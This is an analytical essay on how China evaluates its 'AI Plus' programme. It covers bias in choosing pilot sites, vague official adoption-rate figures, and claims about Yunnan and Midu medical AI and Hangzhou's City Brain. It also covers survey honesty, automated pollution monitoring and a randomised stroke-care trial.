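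*抓好AI应用中试基地建设* (Xu and Pan, 2026), a commentary in the state-run Economic Daily, describes the network of bases as led by the east, the country's richest region, with support from other regions. Poorer provinces also get some. Huanqiu's *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?* (2026) reported that inland Henan, for example, is working on national bases for medicine and farming. In October 2026 the party leadership and the State Council called for bases that suit local conditions, according to *再提“人工智能+”！国务院最新部署* (Zhang, 2026). This call could spread the bases more widely or justify leaving them where the industry already is.

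Other AI programmes have similar entry requirements. The National Energy Administration listed 51 promising uses for its AI pilots and let each province and large state energy company nominate up to ten projects, ranked in order of preference (*关于发布“人工智能+”能源高价值场景清单和组织开展试点申报工作的通知*, 2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2026) asked provinces to recommend their best candidates for new demonstration bases in AI and other fields, and accepted only industrial parks and companies that already led the country. A programme to match AI models with industrial data will concentrate on cities with a good AI industry and plenty of data, according to Securities Times' *两部门发文实施2026年“模数共振”行动* (2026).

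Like the 2017 plan, all these rules favor places that are already strong in AI, yet officials present the results as examples for everyone to copy.

### What 633 earlier experiments reveal

The best evidence on how Chinese officials choose pilot sites comes from *Policy Experimentation in China* (Journal of Political Economy, 2025), in which the economists Shaoda Wang of the University of Chicago and David Yang of Harvard examined the country's policy trials since 1980. Their 2021 working paper gives the methods and numbers in detail.

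They collected 19,812 government documents from a legal database at Peking University and grouped them into 633 experiments, which 98 central ministries and commissions had started. For each experiment they asked whether the places in the trial were already richer than the places outside it. They took GDP per person in the year before the trial and compared the two groups with a t-statistic:

t = (average in pilot places − average elsewhere) ÷ standard error of the difference

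A value near zero means the pilot places looked like the rest, while a large positive value means they were richer by more than chance would easily produce. When a province chose some of its counties as pilots, Wang and Yang compared them only with other counties in that province, so the coast's greater wealth could not create the pattern.

Pilot sites were richer on average than other places in 80.7 percent of the experiments, compared with about half if sites had been chosen at random. In 50.5 percent of the experiments, the gap was large enough to reject representative selection at the 10 percent level, which would happen by chance in about one experiment in ten. Wang and Yang found the same pattern when they compared population or government revenue instead, and when they excluded Beijing, Shanghai and the other cities that report directly to the central government.

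This departs from the guidance of the National Development and Reform Commission, which oversees many of the trials, that sites "should be fairly representative".

Wang and Yang tested several good reasons ministries might have had for starting in rich places. Simpler trials, which involved fewer ministries, favoured rich places slightly more than complicated trials did, so the need for capable administrators to run complicated policies does not seem to explain the bias. The bias was also stronger where ministries had not yet decided whether to adopt the policy, which is evidence against the idea that they used rich places only to showcase policies they had already decided to adopt.

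Local leaders' ambitions and ministers' ties to particular provinces explain more of where trials take place. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial had a 22.3 percent higher chance of promotion, and cities joined more trials when their leaders had more to gain from promotion. After a new minister took office, provinces where the minister had once worked received 28.8 percent more trials from the ministry. These political incentives could account for nearly half of the bias towards rich places in the choice of trial sites.

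During trials, local governments also spent about 5 percent more in the field that the policy concerned, such as farming or infrastructure, and the increase was larger where leaders had stronger hopes of promotion. When a policy went national, the places that now had to adopt it did not raise their spending in the same way. The pilot had therefore tested the policy with extra money that the national rollout lacked.

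The central government could have corrected for all this by discounting good results from rich or free-spending places. To find out whether it did, Wang and Yang looked at counties that received unexpected income from land during a trial because of their terrain and changes in national interest rates, both unrelated to the policy. When a county's land income doubled in this way, the policy on trial there became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. A policy was also more likely to go national if a more ambitious local leader arrived halfway through its trial. The central government apparently credited policies with some results that were due to the extra income or to local leaders' efforts.

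Policies had a 74 percent smaller effect on local economic growth in places that adopted them at national rollout than in the pilot sites.

These findings concern Chinese policy in general. The documents end in 2020, five years before AI Plus, and cover matters such as carbon trading, business licences and crop insurance, so applying the findings to AI is an inference. It seems safe for the choice of sites, because the AI rules explicitly require the strengths that Wang and Yang had to detect with statistics. Most of the AI programmes also rely on volunteers, and in the earlier data, trials with volunteers were less representative than those where the central government assigned the sites. The inference is less secure for extra effort, because we would need similar spending data on AI pilots to know whether officials give them special treatment.

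The preference for rich places as pilot sites weakened somewhat over the decades. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied millions of policy documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that a turn towards central control after 2013 had reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost. AI pilots under today's leadership may therefore differ from the average trial since 1980, though it is hard to say in which direction.

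### How an honest pilot can mislead

A made-up example shows how much these habits could matter. Suppose a new AI system for clinics would raise a health score by 1 point in the first of ten equal-sized counties, 2 points in the second, and so on up to 10 in the last. The average gain would be 5.5 points.

Officials choose the three most promising counties, which would gain 8, 9 and 10 points, or 9 on average. The leaders of those counties know that Beijing is watching, so they add staff and money, which raises the gain by another 3 points. The pilot's reported gain is 12 points, more than twice the true average of 5.5. Without anyone lying or miscounting, the pilot exaggerates the gain by 6.5 points, of which 3.5 come from the choice of counties and 3 from the extra effort.

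Now the ministry tells the other seven counties to copy the pilot. They make no special effort and gain between 1 and 7 points. The average is 4, a third of the gain expected from the pilot. Suppose the system costs each county as much as 6 points of health are worth. It seemed well worth the money at 12 points, but only four of the ten counties would gain more than they spent, and the country as a whole would lose.

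A comparison group drawn from the same sort of county would not solve this problem. If researchers matched the three pilot counties with three equally promising ones that had no AI, they would correctly find a gain of 12, but that result would be a poor guide to the other seven counties. Even a careful evaluation at a pilot site therefore cannot establish what a national programme will do.

The example is exaggerated in one respect, because officials cannot see each county's gain in advance. Choosing by wealth would pick the three counties with the largest gains only some of the time. By contrast, officials choose model cases after seeing the results, so they may reward luck as well as quality. If a hospital's waiting times fell in 2025 partly because the flu season was mild, the hospital would look like a better model than it was, and its waiting times would probably rise the next year.

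### Why failures are harder to find

Wang and Yang found that 46 percent of the policy experiments never became national policy, although the central government had thought all of them promising enough to start. The government openly cancelled few of those that failed. Most stopped expanding, so the sign of failure was usually that no document announcing a national policy appeared. A researcher with a complete archive can detect this, but a visiting delegation or a newspaper reader probably won't.

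Career incentives help explain the silence about failed trials, since taking part in a trial improved an official's chances of promotion only if the trial succeeded. A local leader whose AI project disappoints can stop mentioning it and apply for the next programme.

The entry rules also exclude some awkward cases. *国家自主创新示范区改革典型案例申报要求*, the rules for a 2025 call for model reforms from the country's 23 national innovation zones, allowed a zone to apply only if it had had no major accident, legal or disciplinary violation, or damaging episode of unrest in the previous three years. The case also had to be fit for publication. Wang and Yang similarly found that recent unrest made a city much less likely to host a trial, especially if the central government was choosing. New policies are thus least likely to be tested where residents are angriest with the authorities, although trials of AI in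 policing or city management may be most informative there.

Censorship adds to the problem. The party supervises the news media and censors delete unwelcome posts, so a patient or teacher who has a bad experience with an official AI system has no dependable way to make it public. Independent researchers face limits too. Foreign organisations need official approval for social surveys in China and must work through a licensed local agency. In 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, cut off much of the overseas access to its dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. No one can say how many AI failures have gone unreported for these reasons, so a shortage of bad news from China is weak evidence that AI projects there went well.

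Some bad news does become public. The most widely repeated figure on idle computing centres came from Chinese news outlets, and Wang and Yang could count failed policies because the government keeps so many documents public, including ones it has revoked.

Beijing also criticises projects that exist mainly for show. In December 2023 the party's cyberspace commission issued rules against "formalism at the fingertips", its term for government apps and chat groups that load junior officials with check-ins and reports and do little for residents. Xi Jinping asked a conference on cities in July 2025 whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The anti-corruption bulletin *清风物语* (2026) carried party investigators' notices about two cases of officials with a skewed idea of achievement who had spent public money without regard to real needs. The notices' titles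 do not mention digital projects, so they are better evidence of a general campaign against vanity spending than of a clean-up of AI projects.

Xu and Pan warn that many pilot bases have overlapping roles and no clear way to earn money, and they trace both problems to weak links with the companies that should be using them. They advise regions with little industry to use a neighbour's base instead of blindly building a full set of facilities. In its December article, Xinhua concedes that many earlier AI applications never got beyond the sample stage. It also quotes Zhu Keli, head of a Chinese economic research institute, who wants AI to spread steadily in education, health care and public governance, without anyone rushing to follow a trend.

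This makes it hard to argue that the leadership believes its own publicity or forbids all criticism. Still, neither article names a base or an application that failed. Officials and scholars criticise general tendencies, while praise goes to particular projects, with names and figures. The share of AI pilots that succeeded is therefore hard to calculate, because there is plenty of material on successes but very little on how many pilots there were in total.

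### In defence of showing the best

Defenders can reply that pilots have a different purpose. In *Multiple regions across the country launch construction of national AI application pilot*, Li Chao of the planning commission explains that industries struggle to find suitable technology, inventors struggle to find uses for their inventions, and good applications often cannot get a first customer. The pilot bases are supposed to bring these groups together. A representative sample would be a waste of money for that purpose. If a diagnostic system fails in Shanghai, which has good records and plenty of engineers, there is no point in sending it to a mountain clinic. Whatever its average effect, Midu county's project is useful evidence that a poor county can get medical AI running.

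Testing feasibility is a good defence of the pilots, and it explains the entry requirements better than bad faith would. But a feasibility test can only show that something is possible in favourable conditions, so a ministry that wants to promise the same gains elsewhere needs a second test in ordinary conditions. Feasibility also probably doesn't fully explain the older trials, since Wang and Yang found that ministries favoured rich places even for simple policies that any county could have tried.

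Pilots can also have a political use. *Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public* (2023) reviews work by some scholars who regard pilots as a way for the centre to demonstrate that a policy is correct. A successful trial in Shenzhen may win over doubtful ministries and provinces, which is valuable if the policy is good but could also build support for a bad one.

Other governments and companies also publicise their best work. Software firms publish stories about happy customers, and Wang and Yang themselves point to parallels in America and other Western countries. Early results from Opower, an American energy-saving programme, came from unusually favourable sites and overstated its later effects. Trials by "nudge units", government teams that use small changes in wording or design to influence behaviour, also had smaller effects when officials scaled them up.

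Official disclosure is also imperfect in the United States. Federal agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI, but *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) notes that the rule exempts defence and intelligence, and that auditors found the inventories incomplete or inaccurate. Still, an inventory is at least supposed to include ordinary and disappointing uses, which a list of model cases would leave out even if every official involved were honest.

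Everyone may boast, but some governments and researchers test their ideas in more ordinary places than China does. Wang and Yang cite research that found little favouritism towards rich places among the American states that lead in new policies, and little bias in how two well-known networks of development researchers choose their sites.

China has at times tested a policy in several rounds. From 2003 it tried giving counties more control over their budgets. The first counties were much richer than average, and later rounds brought in poorer ones, until more than 1,100 had taken part. Richer counties gained from the reform and poorer ones lost, and Wang and Yang estimate that the net effect nationwide would have been about zero. The government ended the trial in 2015 without extending it to the whole country. Wang and Yang do not establish that the poor results were the reason, but testing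 in several rounds at least gives a government the chance to notice such results.

By contrast, the central government tested carbon trading in five cities and two provinces, all among the most developed in the country, and expanded it nationwide after a single round. AI Plus could follow either route. A second round in poor counties, with sites chosen by lottery from the applicants, would cost little compared with the computing centres, and the ministries would learn far more from it than from another list of success cases.

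## How benefits are counted in official reports

Chinese reports on what AI projects have achieved, including pilot sites and model cases, rely heavily on adoption rates, usage counts, rankings and opinion surveys. These are mostly proxies for public benefit, and the organisation that supplies the figures often has an interest in reporting high ones.

### Adoption rates

The State Council's AI Plus targets are a rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. On 1 December 2026 Xinhua reported, citing planning commission data, that AI's overall penetration rate in China's key industries had passed 80 percent. The two rates measure different things, so the 80 percent figure does not show that China beat its 2027 target a year early.

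The targets cover AI agents and new-generation smart devices, such as AI phones and connected cars. In the Chinese text of the directive, the State Council calls both targets a *yingyong pujilü*, roughly a rate of widespread use. The planning commission's 80 percent is a *shentoulü*, or penetration rate, for AI in industry. The English translation that CSET published uses "penetration rate" for the 2027 target, which hides the difference between the two terms.

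It is also unclear what the 70 percent is a percentage of. United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that the government gave no guidance on how to measure penetration. The figure could be the share of people who use a smart device or an agent, of new phones and cars that have AI built in, or of companies that use agents. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* takes it to mean more than 70 percent of people in China, which is a reasonable guess.

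The choice matters a great deal. By mid-2026 more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI, just over half the population, according to People's Daily's *人工智能赋能千行百业* (2026). If a chatbot on a phone counts, 70 percent by 2027 looks within reach. If only agents count, it looks a long way off. People's Daily gives 20 million visits a month for AI office agents, and even if every visit came from a different person, that would be less than 2 percent of the population. (Other kinds of agent would add to the total.)

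The municipality of Chongqing, which has more than 30 million people, also set a target for AI adoption before it had a way of measuring it. Its AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), published in July 2026, has a table of 13 indicators with columns for the 2025 position and the 2030 target. The 2025 column gives figures for AI companies (392), high-quality datasets (85) and international conferences (3), but only a dash for the adoption rate. The 2030 target for that rate, 90 percent, is copied from the national target. The city promises to set up a system for monitoring key AI indicators, in line with national arrangements.

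None of the 13 indicators in Chongqing's plan measures outcomes for residents. The plan promises 30 "future hospitals" and 50 "future schools" that use AI, but opening all of them would not show whether patients or pupils are better off.

The vagueness may not matter much if, as Arcesati argues, the percentages are mainly signals. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Carnegie Endowment researcher Sheehan agrees. Sheehan watched a similar campaign, Internet Plus, in 2015 and believes it led to real gains in productivity and government efficiency, along with plenty of waste. So a target with no denominator may still be good policy, but it can't be evidence that the policy worked, because nobody could say what would count as missing it.

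### What the 80 percent might mean

The planning commission's figure at least describes something that has happened. People's Daily adds that 20 industries, including steel, cars and pharmaceuticals, have set up more than 1,000 "application scenarios", or specific uses of AI. Neither People's Daily nor Xinhua lists the key industries or explains what a company must do to be counted.

Other official figures are much lower. Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026), published two days after Xinhua's article, reported that just over 30 percent of larger manufacturers used AI at the end of September. Only 10.6 percent used large models, the technology behind chatbots. The figure for AI use in manufacturing's "key scenarios" was 34.2 percent in the first half of the year.

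Xinhua's Korean-language report *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (2026) puts AI adoption at 30% or more of manufacturers, but counts only those with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million). Smaller workshops tend to have less money and fewer engineers, so the rate for all manufacturers is probably lower.

Even this better-defined figure is hard to track over time. In March, industry minister Li Lecheng told reporters that more than 30 percent of large industrial enterprises had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to RTHK's *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026). Xinhua's *AI emerges as new growth engine for China's industries* (2026) repeated "more than 30 percent" in July, and Economic Daily gave the same figure for September. Either adoption has grown slowly during the first year of the new five-year plan, or "more than 30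 percent" has become a stock phrase that hides the growth. The sources also switch between industrial firms, which include mines and power companies, and manufacturers alone.

Figures of 80 percent and 30 percent could both be accurate, depending on what is counted. Suppose there are ten key industries with 100 factories each, and 30 factories in each industry use AI. An official who counts industries with any AI use would report 100 percent, while one who counts factories would report 30 percent. If those 30 factories are the largest in their industry and produce four-fifths of its output, a count weighted by output gives 80 percent. If every factory has 20 main processes and the 30 factories use AI in only one each, a count of processes gives 1.5 percent.

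The choice of "key" industries could also raise the figure. Sun Xin, an engineer at a state research academy, said in China Daily's *AI integration improving productivity across sectors* (2025) that the depth of AI use varies widely between industries. It is greatest in internet businesses such as search and e-commerce, followed by finance, health care and transport, with manufacturing and energy further behind. An average across industries therefore depends heavily on which ones are included.

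The figures side by side:

| Figure | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | Use of smart devices and AI agents | Not stated |
| Over 80%, late 2026 | "Penetration" of AI | Key industries, not listed |
| 34.2%, first half of 2026 | Use of AI in "key scenarios" | Key scenarios in larger manufacturers, not listed |
| Over 30%, September 2026 | Companies that use AI | Manufacturers with revenue of 20 million yuan or more |
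| 10.6%, September 2026 | Companies that use large models | Apparently the same manufacturers |
| Over 50%, mid-2026 | People who use generative AI | Apparently the whole population |

So the 80 percent figure cannot show whether China is on course for its targets. It is also hard to reconcile with what Yang Chao of the State Council's Development Research Center told China Daily in November about manufacturing. Yang said that strict demands for data and reliability, varied production lines and cost all make it difficult to deploy AI projects at scale. The 30 percent figure therefore seems a better guide to ordinary factories.

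Even a precisely defined adoption rate would not measure whether adoption was worthwhile. A factory that buys an inspection system and switches it off after a month may count the same as one that halves its defects. Arcesati suggests that output per worker in each industry would be a more informative measure than the number of robots installed. The equivalent for a clinic would be the number of patients its doctors diagnose correctly.

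### Counting diagnoses in Yunnan and Midu

Usage counts at least exclude systems that are installed but never used. The Ideas Letter cites "official figures" for Yunnan's 26 million diagnostic suggestions in a year but does not name the office that compiled them.

Midu county has more detailed numbers. Xiong reports that the county's medical AI had logged more than 900,000 calls by April 2026, about 16 months after the project began. More than 300,000 of them went to the module that helps village and township doctors with diagnosis. The rest presumably went to other functions, such as the one that collects patients' symptoms before they see a doctor. Counting all 900,000 calls as diagnoses would therefore overstate the number of diagnoses by a factor of up to three.

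The smaller number is believable. Spread over the county's 97 township health centres and village clinics, 300,000 calls come to about six a day for each. A rural doctor could easily see that many patients. Software also logs the calls automatically, so they are harder to invent than a figure on a form. But the log doesn't show whether a call came from a worried doctor, a trainee trying out the system, or someone whose manager had told them to use it more.

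Turning such a count into a health gain would require several more pieces of information:

- how many separate patients and visits the calls represent, since one visit can produce several suggestions
- how often the AI's suggestion differed from what the doctor already thought
- how often the doctor changed course as a result
- how often that change was right, as judged by specialists who did not know whose opinion was whose
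- what happened to the patients afterwards, including those who had needless tests or took the wrong medicine
- what happened to similar patients in clinics without the system.

The first four can be put into a simple formula. Call the number of visits V, the share in which AI and doctor disagree d, the share of disagreements in which the doctor gives way f, and the share of those changes that are right c. If the doctor had been right whenever the AI was wrong, then

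net gain in correct diagnoses = V × d × f × (2c − 1)

The last term is the share of changes that help minus the share that harm. Suppose, for illustration, that Yunnan's 26 million suggestions came from 10 million visits, that the AI and the doctor disagreed in 10 percent of those visits, and that the doctor adopted the AI's diagnosis in half of those cases. The AI would then have changed 500,000 diagnoses. If 80 percent of the changes were right, 400,000 patients would have got a better diagnosis and 100,000 a worse one, for a net gain of 300,000. If half were right, the net gain would be zero. If 40 percent were right, 100,000 more patients would have got a worse diagnosis than a better one. The official count would be 26 million suggestions in all three cases.

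The health gain would be smaller than the gain in correct diagnoses, because many common illnesses get better even when misdiagnosed. But catching one stroke early could improve health more than correctly diagnosing thousands of colds.

Xiong's figures for accuracy and misdiagnoses in Midu come closer to measuring an outcome, but Xiong gives no source, method or starting level for them. If misdiagnosis means any diagnosis that is not accurate, and accuracy is now 80 percent, the reported 20 percent fall means errors went from 25 in every 100 patients to 20. If Xiong instead means 20 percentage points, errors went from 40 to 20, which would be a much larger improvement. The figures also depend on someone identifying the wrong diagnoses, and a county that has just connected its village clinics to specialists will probably notice more mistakes than before, which would make the improvement look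 smaller than it was.

The developers of Midu's system belong to a university institute with no product to sell, as Xiong points out, so they have less reason to exaggerate than a company would. They still have a reputation to protect, as do hospitals that report on their own use of DeepSeek. The simplest check would be to have doctors from another province review a few hundred of Midu's records, chosen at random.

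### Hangzhou's City Brain

Hangzhou's government and Alibaba Cloud launched City Brain, a traffic management platform, at the end of 2016. It adjusts traffic lights using video from cameras at junctions and GPS data from cars and buses. Police also use it for other purposes. The platform became well known because Hangzhou fell from fifth to 57th among China's most congested cities and traffic at 128 junctions sped up by 15.3 percent.

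In January 2019, CNN reported Hangzhou's fall in the ranking and attributed the explanation to Alibaba, which "says that's because of one of its inventions". In December, Li (2019) gave the explanation without attribution in *Free Flowing*, an article for the state magazine Beijing Review, writing that Hangzhou had dropped from fifth in 2016 to 57th in 2018 "thanks in large part to City Brain". The only person Li quoted about the system was an Alibaba Cloud executive.

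Neither article names the body that compiled the ranking. The likely source is Amap, a mapping service that Alibaba has owned since 2014 and that publishes the best-known ranking of congestion in Chinese cities. If so, Alibaba, which helped build the system and supplied the explanation for the change, also owned the company that ranked the cities. This doesn't mean that anyone rigged the ranking, since Amap collects location data from a huge number of phones and drivers would notice if its traffic maps were badly wrong. But someone independent should check the claim before another city spends money based on it.

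The meaning of the 15.3 percent figure has changed as it has been repeated. When Alibaba presented the trial's first-year results at its cloud computing conference in October 2017, the figure was a cut in travel time in the trial area. Li describes it as an increase in the "fluidity" of traffic at expressway entrances, where City Brain ran half of the traffic lights. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* gives it as the rise in average speed on roads with 128 AI-controlled junctions.

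A journey that takes 15.3 percent less time is 18 percent faster (1 ÷ 0.847 = 1.18), whereas a 15.3 percent rise in speed shortens the journey by only 13.3 percent. The difference is small, but confusing the two suggests that people repeated the number without checking the original measurement.

The claim about ambulances changed more. CNN reported Alibaba's statement that emergency vehicles now reach the scene in half the time they used to. In Li's version, ambulances carry patients to hospital in half the official time limit. A city could meet Li's standard without any improvement if its ambulances had always been fast or the limit was generous.

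Even if every number is right, something other than City Brain may have caused the change. Hangzhou hosted the G20 summit in September 2016 and rebuilt many of its roads beforehand, so traffic that year may have been unusually bad. The city extended metro line 2 in 2017 and line 4 in early 2018, which gave commuters an alternative to driving and presumably reopened some streets narrowed by construction. It has also limited new car registrations since 2014 and restricted driving at rush hour. These limits are older than City Brain, but they could still have affected the ranking because most other cities were not limiting the growth in cars.

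A city's place in a congestion ranking also depends on traffic in the other cities. Hangzhou could fall 52 places with no change on its own roads if traffic elsewhere got worse, or if the compilers added more congested cities to the list. Coordinating signals at 128 junctions also seems unlikely to transform traffic in a city of seven million people. The system coordinated more than 1,000 signals by the time of CNN's report, which makes a citywide effect more plausible, but Hangzhou had already fallen in the ranking by then.

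Some improvement in traffic is still quite likely. The US Federal Highway Administration says that signals that adapt to traffic improve travel times by more than 10 percent on average, and by much more where the old timings were poor. A gain of 13 or 15 percent at City Brain's trial junctions would be consistent with that. A driver for the ride-hailing company Didi, who once needed 40 minutes to drive three kilometres, told CNN that conditions were "much better now". There is therefore reasonable evidence that traffic got faster at some junctions, but very weak evidence that City Brain took Hangzhou from fifth to 57th in congestion rankings.

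Independent estimates are scarce. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, published an essay on Chinese smart cities in which Eugeniu Han, a policy researcher at RAND, noted the "lack of first-hand evidence" on how AI affects public services there. Han still thought that well-managed use of ordinary commercial technology could improve services considerably. The city could have evaluated the system well and cheaply by leaving it off on randomly chosen days, or at randomly chosen junctions, and comparing the traffic.

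In 2025, Hangzhou released a third version of City Brain, which uses large AI models. The 2018 ranking is not evidence of how well that version works.

### Whether people say what they think

Surveys seem to avoid these problems by asking people directly, and Chinese respondents are among the most positive about AI anywhere. Edelman, an American public relations firm, reported in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) that 87 percent of respondents in China trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an earlier survey by the polling company Ipsos, in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of American respondents.

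The polling companies are foreign and have no reason to flatter Beijing, as defenders of the Chinese approach can fairly point out. But state direction may have little to do with the result. In the Ipsos survey, Indonesia reached 80 percent and Thailand 77 percent, and neither has anything like China's AI programme. People in fast-growing Asian economies may expect more from new technology. Such polls also take place online, and Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population, so the villagers whom rural clinics serve are largely missing.

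People in an authoritarian country may not tell pollsters the truth. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024) with a list experiment, in which researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a short list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the party. Respondents report only how many of the statements are true for them. If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second group's is 2.5, the difference suggests that about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has revealed an answer.

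When Carter and colleagues asked directly, more than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Chinese Communist Party. In the list experiments, support was between 50 and 70 percent. The researchers regard even that range as an upper limit, because some respondents may not trust the list format to protect them. They advise scholars to stop using direct questions to measure political opinion in China.

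Timothy Frye and colleagues, who have used list experiments to study support for Vladimir Putin, warned in *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (2023) that the method can, for technical reasons, make a leader look less popular than direct questions do, even when respondents have nothing to hide. Some people probably count carelessly when a list gets longer. Hidden opposition in China may therefore be smaller than the gap of 20 to 40 points suggests, though it would be surprising if there were none.

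Subtracting the same number of points from Chinese trust in AI would be a mistake, because saying that you distrust a chatbot is much less dangerous than saying that you oppose the party. In a survey by the technology company Tencent and the state broadcaster CCTV, nearly 80 percent of respondents said they worried about AI's effect on their privacy, CNN reported in 2019. People evidently felt able to complain about AI to an arm of the state. They might be more careful if asked about an AI system run by the police or their local government. A list experiment on such a system could test this.

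Trust is a poor measure of benefit, even when it is sincere, because patients usually can't tell whether an AI-assisted diagnosis was correct. They may be satisfied with a quick consultation that missed a tumour. Satisfaction surveys are better at measuring what people can judge, such as how long they waited and whether anyone answered their question.

### The pollution monitors

China has already dealt with one large case of unreliable official numbers. Beijing judged local officials partly on air quality, while those officials controlled the readings. This is a principal-agent problem, common in government, in which a superior (the principal) depends on reports from a subordinate (the agent) who wants to look good. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and colleagues, 2022) measures the effect of China's switch to automatic air-pollution monitors.

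As part of its "war on pollution" in the 2010s, the central government installed automatic air monitors that sent data directly to the national authorities, leaving local staff little chance to alter the figures. Cities switched to the new monitors on different dates. Greenstone and colleagues used these dates to make 654 small before-and-after comparisons of PM10, a measure of fine particles in the air, using regression discontinuity with the day of the switch as the cut-off. The air should be much the same in the days just before and just after the switch, so a sudden jump in the readings must come from the way officials measured or reported pollution.

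Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent immediately after China automated its air monitoring, and it stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no matching jump in pollution. If the automatic readings are accurate, a place that reported 100 units before automation had 135, so the old figures left out about a quarter of the pollution. Poor equipment or careless work may explain some of the gap, but careless errors should go in both directions, and these errors made the air look cleaner than it was.

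After automation, people searched online more for face masks and air filters, which suggests that they would have protected themselves earlier if false readings had not hidden how bad the air was.

Critics of Chinese official statistics can cite this study as strong evidence that local officials understate bad news when their careers depend on it. AI adoption rates and model cases give officials similar incentives, but the study covers only pollution and doesn't show that AI figures are wrong by the same 35 percent. Defenders can point out from the same study, as critics often don't, that the central government knew about the problem, paid for technology that would make its own record look worse, and let the public see the results. This is probably the best example of the Chinese state using technology to correct itself, and it gave the public more accurate warnings about air quality.

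Cheating continued after monitoring was automated. In 2018 a court convicted 16 people of tampering with monitors in Linfen, a heavily polluted city in Shanxi province, by blocking them and spraying them with water. But tampering is harder and riskier than changing a number on a form was, because someone has to visit the machine, and doing so leaves evidence and can lead to prison.

The same approach could work for some AI programmes. Beijing could take waiting times directly from hospital appointment systems, or stroke admissions from insurance records, instead of asking each county how well its AI is doing. Automating the reports without measuring outcomes like these would achieve much less. Accurate PM10 readings are useful because breathing PM10 makes people ill, so they give a better idea of the harm. An automated hourly count of AI use could be exact, but a county could still raise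 it by telling its doctors to open the program more often.

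## What studies of medical AI in China found

Researchers have tested some of China's medical AI by measuring patient outcomes instead of counting diagnoses. Defenders of the Chinese approach can cite a solid result from one large randomised trial in stroke care. The evidence for other systems is weaker, and there is least for village clinics, where the claims about equity are strongest.

### Fewer strokes and heart attacks in 77 hospitals

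The stroke trial, GOLDEN BRIDGE II, tested clinical decision support, which is software that suggests diagnoses, tests or treatments to a doctor. Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026) published the results in the BMJ as *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*. In this cluster-randomised trial, 38 hospitals used the system and 39 carried on as usual. Between January 2021 and June 2023, the hospitals enrolled 21,603 patients within seven days of an ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked blood vessel.

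The system identifies damaged areas on the patient's brain scan, classifies the probable cause of the stroke, and recommends treatments from clinical guidelines. The cause matters because a patient whose clot formed in the heart usually needs a different drug from one with a narrowed artery, and the wrong choice makes a second stroke more likely.

Within three months, 320 of the 11,054 patients in the AI hospitals (2.9 percent) had a new stroke or heart attack or died of a vascular cause, compared with 416 of 10,549 (3.9 percent) in the other hospitals. The difference of 1.05 percentage points means the AI hospitals avoided roughly one such event for every 95 patients. After a year, the rates were 4.0 and 5.5 percent, or one event avoided for every 68 patients.

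Zhang and colleagues also adjusted for differences between the two groups and found a hazard ratio of 0.74 at three months, meaning that patients in the AI hospitals had these events at about three-quarters of the rate in the others. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.58 to 0.93, so the true reduction could plausibly be as small as 7 percent or as large as 42 percent. The ratio was the same when the researchers first presented the result, according to the American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II Data Summary from ISC24* (2024).

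Deaths from all causes and the share of patients with a disability did not differ significantly between the groups. A doctor who reviewed the paper for a McMaster University service called the results "slightly anomalous" because of this. The anomaly is probably smaller than it looks, because the system mainly helps prevent the next stroke and cannot undo the damage from the first. If half of the avoided events would have left someone disabled, the disability rate would fall by about 0.5 percentage points. If 10 percent of patients were disabled anyway, chance alone could produce a gap of 0.8 points between groups of this size, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

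The trial's effect on deaths was statistically significant when first reported, but not in the later BMJ paper. NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) reported from a conference in Helsinki that 3 percent of patients in the AI hospitals had died within a year, compared with 3.5 percent elsewhere, a highly significant difference. One likely reason for the change is that the later analysis took fuller account of clustering. Patients in the same hospital share doctors and habits, so 21,603 of them provide less information than the same number of unconnected people. Claims that the trial proved AI saves stroke patients' lives rely on the earlier analysis.

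GOLDEN BRIDGE II was also open-label, so doctors knew whether their hospital had the system. Doctors in the AI hospitals may have taken more care because they knew they were part of a test. It also takes judgement to decide whether a patient who returns with a numb arm has had a new stroke, and a doctor who believes in the system might judge differently. When staff know their hospital's group before they enrol anyone, they can end up enrolling milder cases. Any of these could account for part of the difference.

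Nor can the trial separate the AI from what came with it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II*, describe a "multifaceted intervention", and according to the BMJ Group doctors in the AI hospitals received training on the system. (The design also had 80 hospitals, three more than the results cover, which is a small loss for a trial of this size.)

Doctors in the AI hospitals delivered 91.4 percent of the recommended items of care that applied to their patients, compared with 89.8 percent in the other hospitals. The difference comes to about one additional item for every eight patients, or 12 for each stroke, heart attack or vascular death avoided, which is surprisingly few. The system may have helped in ways that the quality score does not measure, for instance by matching the drug more closely to the cause of the stroke, but chance and the open-label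 design may also have contributed to the difference in outcomes.

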